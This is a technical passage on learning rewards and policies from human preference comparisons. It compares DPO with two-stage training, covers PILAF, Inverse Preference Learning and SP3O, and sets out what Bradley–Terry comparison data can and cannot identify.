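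Restricting one of the models breaks the tie. Take two equally common prompts with the same two possible responses. On the first, a is worth 4 more than b, and on the second it is worth 1 less. With $\beta = 1$, an even reference policy and unlimited comparisons of a with b, the average true reward minus the drift penalty comes out as follows:

| Restriction | Two-stage training | DPO |
|---|---|---|
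| None | 1.473 | 1.473 |
| Policy must treat both prompts alike | 1.008 | 0.906 |
| Reward model must treat both prompts alike | 0.906 | 1.473 |
| Both must treat them alike | 0.906 | 0.906 |

In the second row, two-stage training learns the correct rewards and averages them. The average gap is 1.5, so the policy picks *a* 82% of the time. DPO instead averages the preference probabilities, 98.2% and 26.9%, so its policy picks *a* 63% of the time. The strong preference on the first prompt loses most of its effect on the average because a probability can't exceed 1. In the third row, the reward model averages the preferences before the policy is trained, so even a flexible policy can't recover the differences between prompts.

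These rows match the general results of Shi and colleagues, in which a weak policy class favours two-stage training and a weak reward class favours DPO. If both classes are weak, either method can do better, unless the classes correspond exactly. In that case the two methods tie, and online DPO can beat both. Weak reward models occur in practice. Shi and colleagues cite a 2022 system with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and a 175-billion-parameter policy.

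With limited data, the two routes can perform differently even if both models are flexible enough. Shi and colleagues construct a task in which only $k$ of $d$ features affect the reward. With $n$ comparisons, DPO's error is at least of order $d/n$, while a reward model restricted to a few features can achieve about $k \log d / n$. For $d = 1{,}000$, $k = 5$ and $n = 10{,}000$, ignoring constants, these are 0.1 and 0.0035. But fitting the restricted model means searching over sets of features, which quickly requires a lot of computation. A more practical method penalises the absolute size of the weights, but its error is only guaranteed to be within about $\sqrt{k \log d / n}$, or 0.059. Beyond about 29,000 comparisons, this bound exceeds DPO's lower bound, so the practical method's proven advantage is limited to smaller datasets.

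Poor coverage is a problem for both. Suppose no comparison includes a third response, c, and 73.1% of people prefer a to b. With $\beta = 1$ and a uniform reference policy, every policy that makes a 2.7 times as probable as b minimises the DPO loss, including one that picks c 99% of the time. Training can therefore lower the loss while a and b both become less probable.

Fitting a reward model to the same data doesn't determine the reward of c either, which is why the theorem of Swamy and colleagues can hold regardless of coverage. But if the rewards of a and b are 1 and 0, c would need a reward of about 5.9 for the trained policy to pick it 99% of the time. If its reward were 0.5, the policy would pick it 31% of the time. The policy also samples c during training, which offline DPO never does, so the engineer has a chance to notice the mistake and ask people about c.

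Most experiments favour methods that sample during training. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared DPO with GRPO, a policy gradient method, on mathematics with checkable answers and on following open-ended instructions. Online and semi-online DPO performed about as well as GRPO, and all three strongly outperformed offline training. This suggests that much of the advantage usually attributed to reinforcement learning comes from sampling responses during training, since DPO performs similarly when it does the same.

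That still leaves a puzzle, because sampling from a model creates no new information about what people want, and summarising the comparisons in a reward model can only lose some. Swamy and colleagues investigated this with language models that summarise posts, using the DPO optimiser for both online and offline training so that the choice of optimiser couldn't explain the difference. The hypothesis they found the least evidence against is that judging a response is often simpler than writing one. If so, a simple reward model is easier to learn from limited comparisons, and reinforcement learning narrows the search to policies that are optimal for simple rewards.

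### Choosing pairs so that the gradients agree

Fresh samples don't by themselves make the DPO gradient point in the direction of the true policy gradient. For small errors in the implicit reward,

$$\sigma(\Delta r) - \sigma(\Delta \hat r_\theta) \approx \sigma'(\Delta \hat r_\theta)\,(\Delta r - \Delta \hat r_\theta).$$

Compared with the policy gradient, each pair has an extra factor $\sigma'(\Delta \hat r_\theta)$. This factor is 0.25 when the pair's implicit rewards are equal and 0.045 when they differ by 3, so uniform sampling from the current policy gives too little weight to pairs that the policy already ranks confidently.

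PILAF, the sampling scheme of Feng and colleagues, cancels this factor by making such pairs more common, in proportion to $1/\sigma'$. The scheme follows from the identity

$$\frac{1}{\sigma'(\Delta \hat r_\theta)} = 2 + e^{\Delta \hat r_\theta} + e^{-\Delta \hat r_\theta}.$$

The constant corresponds to drawing both responses from $\pi_\theta$. The exponentials correspond to drawing one response from a policy proportional to $\pi_\theta e^{\hat r_\theta}$ and the other from one proportional to $\pi_\theta e^{-\hat r_\theta}$. These are the tilted policies described earlier. Mixing the two kinds of pairs in the right proportion, and weighting each prompt to cancel the remaining normalising constants, gives

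$$\nabla_\theta L = -\frac{\beta}{\bar Z_\theta}\,\nabla_\theta J + \text{a second-order error},$$

where $\bar Z_\theta$ is a positive number. To first order, fitting the comparisons now moves the policy in the direction that most increases the true objective.

With one parameter, the two gradients can differ only in size, so showing an effect on direction requires two parameters. Suppose the agent faces two separate choices between a and b, with $\theta$ equal to 0 for the first and 3 for the second, and that the true gap is 0.5 larger than $\theta$ in each. At $\beta = 1$, the first component of the true gradient is 5.5 times the second. Uniform sampling raises this ratio to 37, so the second choice contributes little to the update. PILAF's theoretical version gives a ratio of 6.8, or 5.8 if the true gaps exceed $\theta$ by 0.1 instead of 0.5.

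The approximation is good only near the right answer. The bound on the second-order error is the average squared error in the reward gaps times a constant containing $1 + e^{2R}$, where $R$ is the largest possible reward. That factor is about 8 for $R = 1$ and 22,000 for $R = 5$.

The practical version takes shortcuts that the theorem doesn't cover. It drops the prompt weights, uses the tilted pair half the time, and applies the tilt one token at a time by combining the outputs of the current and reference models. Generating a pair takes about three forward passes on average instead of two.

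Feng and colleagues tested it on Llama-3.1-8B with $\beta = 0.1$, using prompts from a dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue and a separate reward model as the judge. They collected response pairs either in a large batch before each round of training (the iterative setup) or at every step (the online setup). "Vanilla" sampling draws both responses from the current policy. Best-of-8 takes eight responses and pairs the one with the highest implicit reward with the one with the lowest, and the hybrid method pairs a response from the current policy with one from the reference.

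| Sampling | Iterative: reward | Iterative: drift | Iterative: objective | Online: reward | Online: drift | Online: objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | −10.16 | 35.20 | −13.68 | −4.96 | 21.50 | −7.11 |
| Best-of-8 | −10.13 | 32.38 | −13.37 | −5.54 | 12.35 | −6.77 |
| Hybrid | −10.51 | 22.86 | −12.80 | −6.42 | 16.46 | −8.96 |
| PILAF | −9.80 | 25.01 | −12.30 | −4.88 | 15.42 | −6.42 |

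PILAF had the best reward and overall objective in both setups. Less drift accounted for most of its advantage over vanilla sampling: 1.02 of the 1.38 points in the iterative setup and 0.61 of the 0.69 online. The rewards were close, especially online, and the published tables don't report variation between runs. In another online test, Feng and colleagues started from a policy that had overfitted an old dataset. Vanilla sampling drifted quickly with diminishing gains in reward, while PILAF was unstable at first but ended with a higher reward and much less drift.

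Better sampling doesn't help a policy that is too limited. In the example where the policy must treat two prompts alike, PILAF draws the same mixture of pairs for both, so online DPO still picks response *a* 63% of the time instead of 82%. Shi and colleagues prove that such cases exist. The errors in the implicit reward can't become small in these cases, so the first-order approximation never becomes accurate.

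### Recovering the reward from a Q-function

DPO relies on the prompt-only term cancelling. In a task with many steps, the same rearrangement gives

$$r(s,a) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)} + V(s) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')].$$

When a language model writes text, the next state is the text so far plus the chosen token. Without discounting, the values cancel from one step to the next, leaving only the value of the prompt, which both responses share. A robot on slippery ground may end up in a state that is better or worse than expected, so the values no longer cancel. They also don't cancel when two clips start from different states.

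Hejna and Sadigh (2023), in *Inverse Preference Learning*, handle this by learning the action values and calculating the reward from them. For a fixed policy, rearranging the Bellman equation gives

$$r_Q(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')],$$

so each Q-function corresponds to exactly one reward. In the repeated two-action example with $\gamma = 0.9$ and $x = 1$, $V$ is 13.13 and $Q(\text{a})$ is 12.82. Subtracting $0.9 \times 13.13$ returns the reward of 1.

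The algorithm sums $r_Q$ along each recorded segment, puts the sums into the Bradley–Terry loss, and adjusts $Q$ to predict people's answers. It then improves the estimate of $V$ with an ordinary reinforcement learning update and repeats. The loss uses every step of a segment, unlike in Meta-Reward-Net, which used only the first.

The constant that comparisons can't determine is a problem here because it changes $Q$. In a task that never ends, with $\gamma = 0.99$, adding 1 to every reward adds 100 to every action value. Hejna and Sadigh therefore add a penalty of weight $\lambda$ on the squared rewards. They prove that the method reaches the optimal policy for the penalised reward if the underlying reinforcement learning algorithm converges and the penalised loss has a single minimum.

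That reward differs slightly from the human's. In the single-choice example with 73.1% of people preferring a, $\lambda = 0.1$ and the squares averaged over both actions, the gap settles at about 0.80 instead of 1. But removing the penalty did far more harm in the experiments, where the score fell from 74 to 10 on a simulated hopping robot and from 58 to 14 on a robot arm that moves a can.

Hejna and Sadigh compared their method with a conventional reward network on eight datasets of recorded robot behaviour with human preferences. Both methods used the same offline learning algorithm, with five runs each. Hejna and Sadigh describe theirs as equal or better on six of the eight datasets, counting scores within 5% of the best as ties. It had the higher average score on two, and its mean over all eight was 79.2, compared with 83.7 for the reward network. Its results varied less between runs,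 with an average standard deviation of 4.8, compared with 8.2.

It used about 279,000 parameters, 20% fewer than the conventional method and less than a tenth as many as a transformer-based reward model. It outscored the transformer-based model on five of the eight datasets. When it and the conventional method were each limited to about 14,000 parameters, the conventional method's reward network couldn't fit the data adequately and performed worse. In five other robot tasks with 500 to 4,000 artificial comparisons, neither method was consistently better. The evidence supports dropping the separate network to save memory and tuning, although doing so somewhat lowered average performance on the human data. The implied reward keeps changing as $V$ changes, which made training unstable on some datasets.

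### From segments to a policy gradient

Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, don't fit a reward or a Q-function at all. They use people's answers directly as estimates of how much better one segment is than another. If a share $\hat P$ of judges prefers segment $\zeta_1$ to $\zeta_2$, the Bradley–Terry model implies a difference of

$$D(\zeta_1,\zeta_2) = \log \frac{\hat P}{1-\hat P}.$$

This difference takes the place of the return in a policy gradient. When the policy being trained also produced the segments, the gradient estimate is the average of $D(\zeta_1,\zeta_2)$ times the summed scores of $\zeta_1$, with $\zeta_2$ serving as a noisy baseline. In the two-action example with a true gap of 4, the average is $4p(1-p)$, which equals the policy gradient for that reward. For later updates on the same segments, the method reweights each segment by how much more or less probable its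 actions are under the new policy, and limits the weights as in PPO.

A short segment leaves out the later consequences of its actions. Assmus and colleagues therefore assume that people judge a segment by its discounted rewards plus the value of its final state and action under the current policy. A person would then prefer a robot moving towards its goal to one moving away, even if both clips show the same average distance. With this assumption, and with later segments sampled less often to reflect discounting, they prove

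$$\nabla_\theta J = \frac{1}{1-\gamma^L}\,\nabla_\theta J_{\text{seg}},$$

where $J_{\text{seg}}$ is the expected value of a segment of $L$ steps. The final value restores the correct action values, and the sampling restores the correct visits to each state. The policy gradient theorem needs only these two ingredients. The constant, about 5.5 for $\gamma = 0.99$ and $L = 20$, doesn't affect the direction.

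Suppose that people misjudge the final value by up to $\nu$ and watch $N$ steps in total. With probability $1-\delta$, the error in the estimated value is at most

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{L \log(2/\delta)}{N}} + \gamma^{L-1}\nu.$$

Longer segments reduce the effect of the misjudgment but leave fewer segments to average. At $\gamma = 0.99$, lengthening segments from 5 steps to 50 makes the first term 3.2 times as large and reduces the second from 96% to 61% of $\nu$. In experiments on the simulated HalfCheetah robot with 4,000 random seeds, the best segment length increased with the number of steps judged, as predicted.

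In the main robot experiments, Assmus and colleagues compared SP3O with online DPO and two other methods without a reward model, P3O and ZPG. P3O is a similar clipped policy gradient method that uses pairs of full runs. ZPG estimates the gradient by comparing the policy with slightly altered copies. On Ant, HalfCheetah and Swimmer, SP3O outperformed every other method at the longest horizon with at least one of its three segment lengths. Each result is an average over 100 seeds.

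The comparison gave online DPO, P3O and SP3O the same viewing time, but SP3O received many more judgments. For runs of 1,000 steps, online DPO and P3O each received 45 pairs per update, while SP3O with 20-step segments received 2,250. Each pair had 50 simulated judgments, so over 100 updates SP3O used more than 11 million judgments, while online DPO and P3O used 225,000 each. ZPG received only 25 pairs of full runs per update, so it also had less viewing time. The simulated judge based the final value on what happened after the segment ended, which a person watching a 20-step clip couldn't know. SP3O's advantage would probably be smaller with real people.

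With few judges per pair, the log-odds formula can give an infinite estimated difference because all the judges may agree. At a true gap of 4, this happens about 40% of the time with 50 judges. In a test on GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter language model, Assmus and colleagues used only the direction of each preference, setting $D$ to $+1$ or $-1$. This avoids infinite estimates but discards the strength of the preference, on which the link to the true policy gradient depends.

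That test trained the model to produce less toxic text, as judged by an automatic classifier. SP3O compared single sentences instead of full continuations. Over five seeds, SP3O achieved lower toxicity than online DPO for the same drift from the original model, and about the same toxicity as P3O. With longer continuations, SP3O reduced toxicity in fewer steps, while the other two methods slowed down.

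Neither set of experiments included a method with a learned reward model, so they show the benefit of using segments instead of full runs, but not whether leaving out the reward model helps. A learned reward can score any number of new runs after people stop giving judgments, whereas SP3O needs new judgments throughout training. Assmus and colleagues suggest training a model to predict the judgments, but acknowledge that this model could have the same problems as a reward model.

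## What comparisons can and cannot determine

No method of computing gradients can recover the part of a reward that the comparisons leave undetermined. To see how much the comparisons determine, it is easiest to assume unlimited data from people who answer exactly as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, though real people may not.

At most, comparisons can determine the reward up to changes that leave every preference probability the same, not the exact reward for every state and action. Finding an optimal policy requires less, since any reward with the same optimal policies as the true one is enough. Suppose the true rewards in the two-action example are 4 for a and 0 for b. Comparisons of a with b determine the gap of 4 but can't distinguish these rewards from 5 and 1. Any positive gap is enough to identify a as the better action.

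*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives a general test for whether an ambiguity matters. A reward $r$ would produce data $f(r)$, and the engineer wants to compute some $g(r)$ from the reward, such as its optimal policies. The data are sufficient if any two rewards with the same $f$ also have the same $g$.

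### Comparisons among a fixed set of items

Comparisons among finitely many items, such as chess players or recorded runs, form a graph with a point for each item and an edge between any two items that people compare. If the graph is connected, meaning that each pair of items has a path of edges between them, then the exact preference probabilities on the edges determine the reward $r_i$ of every item $i$, up to one shared constant.

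The proof is short. Let $P_{ij}$ be the probability that a person prefers $i$ to $j$. On each edge, the Bradley–Terry model gives

$$\log \frac{P_{ij}}{1-P_{ij}} = r_i - r_j.$$

The gaps along a path from a reference item to any other item add up to the difference between their rewards. Given the gaps, the reference item's reward therefore determines all the others. Adding the same constant to every reward changes no gap, so the data can't determine that constant.

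For example, if 88.1% of people prefer a to b and 73.1% prefer b to c, the gaps are 2 and 1. The gap between a and c is therefore 3, so 95.3% of people should prefer a to c, even if nobody has compared them. With $N$ items, $N-1$ edges are enough to determine every gap if they connect all the items. Further edges test the model, because the gaps around a closed loop must add up to zero.

A disconnected comparison graph leaves more of the reward function undetermined. Suppose people compare a with b and c with d, and the data imply that a's reward is 1 higher than b's and c's is 1 higher than d's. Rewards of (1, 0) for the first pair and (1, 0) for the second fit the data perfectly, but so do (1, 0) and (11, 10). An agent choosing between a and d should pick a under the first set of rewards and d under the second. More votes on the same two pairs would not show which set is correct.

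Preference data for language models usually consist of many separate groups of responses, with no comparisons linking one group to another. Sun and colleagues point out that a typical dataset has about $N/2$ comparisons for $N$ prompt–response pairs, so each response appears in only one comparison. By contrast, a public ranking of chatbots used more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models, and each model took part in over 26,000 of them on average. A reward model for individual responses can work only because it calculates rewards from features that many responses share.

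Shared features don't remove all the ambiguity. If people compare responses only to the same prompt, then for any function $b(s)$ of the prompt, the rewards $r(s,y)$ and $r(s,y) + b(s)$ give identical preferences. A feature such as the prompt's length has the same value for both responses, so the comparisons contain no information about its weight.

The offset $b(s)$ acts like a baseline, so it doesn't affect a policy that answers each prompt separately. But it does affect comparisons of scores across prompts. If an engineer discards every response that scores below 2, this might remove all the answers to one prompt and none of the answers to another only because their offsets differ. The same problem arises between kinds of task. If people compare poems only with poems and code only with code, the data give no basis for comparing a poem's reward with a program's, as Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues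 (2025) note in *ResponseRank*.

Sun and colleagues see no inherent advantage in comparing only responses to the same prompt. Comparisons across prompts would connect the separate pieces of the graph, although people might find it hard to say whether a good poem is better than a mediocre program.

### From probabilities to votes

A connected graph is enough if the engineer knows the exact probabilities, but not if the engineer has only a finite number of votes. Suppose a beats b in seven of ten comparisons, and b beats c in all five of theirs. The graph is connected, but lowering c's reward always makes the five results more probable, so the maximum-likelihood estimate of that reward diverges to minus infinity.

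Lester Ford showed in 1957 that if each comparison is drawn as an arrow from winner to loser, a unique finite estimate exists, apart from the shared constant, exactly when one can follow arrows from every item to every other item. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (Bong and Rinaldo, 2021) gives the equivalent condition that however the items are divided into two groups, some item in each group has beaten an item in the other.

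To see why this is necessary, suppose one group has never lost to the rest. Raising all of its rewards by the same amount leaves the predictions within each group unchanged and makes its wins over the rest more probable. The likelihood therefore keeps rising, or stays the same if the groups were never compared, so it has no unique finite maximum.

The condition is also sufficient. If the rewards spread apart without limit, some item ends up far below another. By assumption, a chain of wins leads from the low item to the high one. Somewhere in that chain, an item beat another whose reward is now far higher, so the model gives that result a probability close to zero. The likelihood therefore falls towards zero as the rewards spread, so its maximum is at finite values. The maximum is unique up to the shared constant because the log-likelihood curves downward in every other direction.

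*Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) extends Ford's theorem to other ways of choosing the constant. For example, the condition on the arrows is the same whether an engineer sets one item's reward to zero or makes the rewards sum to zero.

When the condition fails, some estimated preference probabilities can be exactly 0 or 1, as Butler and Whelan discuss in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*. This isn't rare when preferences are strong. With a true gap of 4 in the two-action example, all 100 voters choose a about 16% of the time. One repair, which *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) attributes to Conner and Grant, is to add a small number $\varepsilon$ to every count of wins. This makes the estimated gap finite, but its size then depends mostly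 on $\varepsilon$. If a wins 100 to 0, $\varepsilon = 0.5$ gives a gap of $\log(100.5/0.5) \approx 5.3$, while $\varepsilon = 0.01$ gives 9.2.

### Why noisy answers fix the scale

In the Bradley–Terry model, the randomness in people's answers sets the unit of reward. If the log-odds of a preference are $\beta$ times the reward gap, the data determine $\beta r$, and knowing $\beta$ then gives the scale of $r$. For example, log-odds of 4 mean a reward gap of 4 if $\beta = 1$ and 2 if $\beta = 2$. This difference doesn't affect an optimal policy without an entropy bonus. But a soft-optimal agent with $\tau = 1$, choosing between the two options, picks the preferred one 98.2% of the time if the gap is 4 and 88.1% if it is 2.

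Perfectly consistent answers contain less information than answers that vary. If everyone always prefers a to b, the engineer learns that a has the higher reward, but not by how much. Skalse and colleagues prove that error-free rankings of trajectory segments never determine the scale of the reward. In some environments, these rankings determine only the order of the rewards and which of them are zero.

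Other environments reveal more. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and another gives $1+\gamma$. A single use of the second then ties with two uses of the first, and this tie fixes the ratio between the rewards. (The printed proof by Skalse and colleagues has the ratio the wrong way round.)

When outcomes are uncertain, ranking them is not enough to determine the best choice. Suppose a great outcome is worth 1, a bad one 0 and a mediocre one $m$. The agent can take the mediocre outcome for certain or accept a gamble with an equal chance of the great and bad ones. The gamble is worth 0.5, so it is better if $m = 0.3$ and worse if $m = 0.7$, although the ranking of the three outcomes is the same in both cases. People could show whether $m$ is above or below 0.5 by comparing the gamble with the mediocre outcome. Preferences over enough such gambles determine each run's total reward up to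 a constant and a positive scale factor.

### Constants and potential shaping in trajectories

When people compare trajectories, the data depend on sums of rewards, which allows errors in the individual rewards to cancel. Adding a constant $c$ to every reward adds $cT$ to the undiscounted sum for a segment of $T$ steps. For two segments of lengths $T_1$ and $T_2$, the log-odds change by

$$c\,(T_1 - T_2).$$

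A constant $c$ added to the reward at every step cancels when the two segments are equally long. If one segment has 10 steps and the other has 12, the constant shifts the log-odds by $2c$, so comparisons between segments of different lengths can determine it.

Adding a constant to the reward at every step doesn't change the best policy in a task that never ends, but it can if the agent controls when the task ends. Suppose a robot can finish a job now, for a reward of 1, or wait, for a reward of 0. With $\gamma = 0.9$ it should finish. Adding 0.2 to the reward at every step makes finishing worth 1.2 and waiting forever worth $0.2/(1-0.9) = 2$, so the robot should now wait. Comparisons between clips of equal length can't distinguish these two rewards. Christiano and colleagues rescaled their predicted rewards to a mean of zero, which sets the constant by convention and is risky in tasks that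 the agent can cut short.

Potential shaping is a broader ambiguity. It picks any function $\Phi$ of the state and adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. In a discounted sum over $n$ steps, each intermediate $\Phi$ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, which leaves

$$\gamma^n \Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0).$$

Shaping therefore leaves a comparison unchanged exactly when this quantity is the same for both segments. This holds, for instance, if the two segments have the same length, starting state and final state. For runs that continue forever, the end term vanishes, so $\Phi$ only has to be equal at the two starting states.

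Comparing clips that end in different states can reveal shaping. Suppose two 10-step clips start in the same state and have equal true reward, but the first ends where $\Phi = 1$ and the second where $\Phi = 0$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, shaping adds 0.349 to the log-odds of preferring the first clip, which raises the predicted probability from 50% to 59%. A person who judges by the true reward would still choose each clip half the time.

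These cancellations require the preference model and the agent to use the same discount. Christiano and colleagues summed rewards without discounting, so shaping with $\gamma < 1$ leaves an extra term, $-(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{n-1}\Phi(s_t)$. Shaping can then change the predicted preference between two clips that start and end in the same states but take different routes between them.

When shaping cancels in the data, it also leaves the agent's optimal and soft-optimal policies in that environment unchanged. It lowers the value of every action in state $s$ by the same amount, $\Phi(s)$, so the advantages stay the same. In an endless task, adding a constant to every reward is shaping with the same $\Phi$ in every state. But in a task that ends, $\Phi$ must be zero once the run is over, so adding a constant is not shaping. This is why it could change the waiting robot's best choice.

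### What different kinds of data leave open

Skalse and colleagues work out the remaining ambiguity for many kinds of data, assuming unlimited amounts and a known model of how people or agents choose. Their rewards can depend on the next state, which creates an additional ambiguity for data from an agent's choices. That ambiguity disappears for rewards $r(s,a)$, as in the table:

| Data | What stays undetermined | Enough to find an optimal policy in the same environment? |
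|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry comparisons of segments of every length, including empty ones | Nothing that can occur | Yes |
| Bradley–Terry comparisons of complete runs | Shaping with equal $\Phi$ in all starting states, and rewards the agent can't reach | Yes |
| Error-free rankings of segments | At least the scale, and in some environments all but the order and the zeros | Not always |
| Error-free preferences between gambles over complete runs | The same as for complete runs, plus the scale | Yes |
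| The policy of a soft-optimal agent with a known temperature | Shaping | Yes |
| The set of all optimal policies | All but which actions are optimal | Yes |

The strong result in the first row comes from comparing a one-step segment with an empty one, where the log-odds equal the reward itself. It doesn't apply to the usual comparisons, in which people judge two clips of equal length. Skalse and colleagues leave for future work the case where segment length is restricted.

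The last row describes the weakest aim, a reward with the right optimal policies. One can construct every such reward by choosing any number $\Psi(s)$ as the value of each state and setting

$$r'(s,a) = \Psi(s) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}[\Psi(s')] - \ell(s,a),$$

where the loss $\ell$ is zero for the originally optimal actions and positive for all others. Shaping changes $\Psi$ and keeps the losses. A reward that only has to give the right optimal policies can have any positive losses at all, however large or small the true ones are.

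The answers in the table's last column all assume that the environment stays the same. Suppose that in a simulator, a robot can go through a left or a right door and the true reward is zero either way. With $\gamma = 0.9$, shaping with $\Phi = 10$ in the left room and zero elsewhere adds 9 for choosing the left door and subtracts 10 at the next step. The discounted total is $9 - 0.9 \times 10 = 0$, so comparisons of complete runs can't reveal the change. If the left door in the real building leads somewhere else, the robot still gets the 9, but the 10 is never subtracted.

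For rewards that also depend on the next state, Skalse and colleagues prove the stronger result that data from an agent's policy place no limit on the average reward for any state and action whose transition probabilities change.

Combining sources can reduce the ambiguity if each source determines something the other doesn't. Skalse and colleagues find that most sources have similar gaps within a single environment, so they suggest collecting data from several environments. In the door example, comparing runs in a second building with a different layout would expose the false bonus.

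### Fisher information

With limited data, some parts of a reward may be determined in principle but very poorly in practice. The Fisher information measures how precisely the comparisons determine the reward parameters $x$. For one pair, write

$$g = \nabla_x R_x(\zeta_1) - \nabla_x R_x(\zeta_2)$$

for the difference in reward gradients and $p$ for the probability that the person prefers $\zeta_1$. The gradient of the log-likelihood is $(\mu - p)\,g$, the negative of the comparison loss's gradient. The label $\mu$ is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, so the average of $(\mu - p)^2$ is $p(1-p)$. The Fisher information is the average outer product of the gradient with itself:

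$$I(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{pairs}}\big[\,p(1-p)\; g\,g^\top\,\big].$$

The matrix $I(x)$ also equals the average curvature of the comparison loss at the true parameters. With $n$ independent comparisons, the estimate's covariance is approximately $I(x)^{-1}/n$ if $I(x)$ is invertible. The factor $p(1-p)$ makes close contests the most informative, and $g$ determines which parameters a pair can help estimate.

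For any direction $v$ in parameter space,

$$v^\top I(x)\, v = \mathbb{E}_{\text{pairs}}\big[\,p(1-p)\,(g \cdot v)^2\,\big].$$

Since $p(1-p)$ is never zero, this is zero only if $g \cdot v = 0$ for every pair that people might see. Moving $x$ slightly along such a null direction $v$ changes no predicted preference to first order. If there are no null directions, the matrix has full rank and the comparisons identify $x$ locally, meaning that no other nearby parameters give the same predicted preferences.

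When each item has its own reward, $g$ is 1 for one item in the pair, −1 for the other and 0 for the rest. Each connected piece of the graph then has one null direction, which adds the same constant to every reward in that piece. Bong and Rinaldo use the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of this matrix to predict whether the votes will meet Ford's condition. With $d$ items and $n$ comparisons, if the eigenvalue is at least $2 \log d / n$, the condition fails with probability at most $2/\sqrt{d}$. For 100 items with reward gaps of at most 4 and equally many comparisons of every pair, about 26,000 comparisons, or five to six per pair, guarantee at least an 80% chance of a finite estimate.

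Local identification is also global for a reward that is linear in $x$, but it may not be for other rewards. If the reward gap is $x^2$ and its true value is 4, the information at $x = 2$ is positive, but $x = -2$ fits equally well. Zero information can also occur when the solution is unique. If the true gap is 0, only $x = 0$ fits, yet the information there is zero because $x^2$ is flat. Neural networks have many weight settings that give exactly the same reward, so their null directions are often harmless.

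The formula for the trained policy's score shows which null directions affect the agent's policy. Changing $x$ in the direction $v$ leaves the soft-optimal policy unchanged to first order if $A^{\nabla r}(s,a) \cdot v = 0$ for every state and action. If this equation holds for every null direction of the Fisher information, the data are sufficient to determine the policy, at least locally. This is a local version of the condition that Skalse and colleagues place on $f$ and $g$. With equal-length clips, the constant reward is always a null direction, and it satisfies the equation in an endless task but not in the task where the robot can choose between finishing and waiting.

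The reward for Tien and colleagues' feeding robot had a nearly null direction. In nearly all of the recordings, the robot approached from the front, where signed and absolute distance to the mouth are equal. The comparisons could therefore determine the combined weight on these two features, but they contained almost no information about how to divide it between them.

### Collecting informative comparisons

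With a true gap of 4 in the two-action example, $p(1-p)$ is 0.0177. A pair of identical actions contributes nothing because $g = 0$, so the information depends on how often the two actions differ:

| How the pairs arise | Share with different actions | Information per pair | Pairs needed for a standard error of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always a against b | 100% | 0.0177 | about 230 |
| Both actions drawn uniformly | 50% | 0.0088 | about 450 |
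| Both actions from the soft-optimal policy at $\tau = 1$ | 3.5% | 0.0006 | about 6,400 |

The soft-optimal policy gives one-fourteenth of the information that uniform sampling gives. At a gap of 8, it would give about 1/750, because a stronger preference makes the agent less likely to try b. A stronger preference also makes each vote less informative. These estimates depend on very few surprising answers, since in all three rows about 230 pairs compare a with b and only around four of those votes are for b.

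An agent that has learned its task well is therefore a poor source of comparisons for measuring the reward. An engineer can keep some runs from earlier policies or from deliberately varied ones, as Christiano and colleagues did by starting with an untrained agent. Changing how pairs are drawn is safer than using an objective that shifts the reward to make the pairs more informative, as the one with its minimum near 1.2 does.

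Intermediate actions can also help. Suppose a third action, c, has a reward of 2. The engineer can use half of the comparisons on a against c and half on c against b, then add the two estimated gaps. Each vote is much less predictable, and the comparisons give about 49% more information per vote about the total gap than comparing a with b directly. For a gap of 8 with an action exactly in the middle, the same approach gives about 13 times as much information as direct comparison. Too many intermediate actions make the estimate less precise, however, because each additional gap needs its own share of the votes. With a gap of 4, using three intermediate actions is worse than comparing a with b directly.

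Uniform sampling isn't a good general rule, because most random strings of words are nonsense, and comparing two of them would reveal almost nothing about which good answer people prefer. With many parameters, the engineer should look for pairs whose $g$ has a large component in the directions the existing data measure worst, especially directions that affect the policy.

How precise the estimate needs to be depends on its use. If the engineer estimates the gap as 3 instead of 4, the soft-optimal agent at $\tau = 1$ picks a with probability 95.3% instead of 98.2%, which may not matter much. But the same error can reverse a ranking if the agent can also choose between a sure outcome worth 1 and a risky action that leads to a with probability 30% and to b otherwise. The risky action is worth 1.2 if the gap is 4, but only 0.9 if it is 3.

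### Data about preference strength

Each comparison provides more information if it records how strong the preference is. A single vote shows only which response the voter preferred. If many people vote on the same pair, the share of votes for each response indicates the strength, but datasets for language models often contain just one vote per pair. The reward model then has to learn strengths from how preferences vary across similar pairs.

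Comparing the strengths of preferences would settle the earlier choice between a gamble and a mediocre outcome, because the gamble is better exactly when the preference for great over mediocre is stronger than the preference for mediocre over bad. Kaufmann and colleagues cite a 1955 result by Patrick Suppes and Muriel Winet that, under reasonable assumptions, rankings of these strengths determine the rewards up to an added constant and a scale factor.

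ResponseRank trains a reward model on rankings of this kind. It needs a rough measure of preference strength, such as how quickly a person answered or how many annotators agreed. It sorts comparisons from strongest to weakest within groups where the measure should be consistent, such as one annotator's answers, so a slow reader's answers don't all count as weak preferences.

Each comparison $q$ then gets a score $s(q)$, the predicted reward of the preferred item minus that of the rejected one. ResponseRank adds an artificial item with a score of zero at the bottom of each ranking. The probability that comparison $q$ comes next in the ranking is

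$$\frac{e^{s(q)}}{\sum_{q'} e^{s(q')}},$$

where the sum runs over everything not yet ranked. With a single comparison in the group, this is the Bradley–Terry probability $\sigma(s(q))$, so the method can also use data without any measure of strength.

Suppose the group has two comparisons, and the data rank the first as stronger. If their predicted gaps are 2 and 1, the ranking has probability $0.665 \times 0.731 = 0.486$. If the gaps are 1 and 2, it has probability 0.216. The ordinary comparison loss is the same in both cases, since both have one gap of 1 and one gap of 2, each in the right direction.

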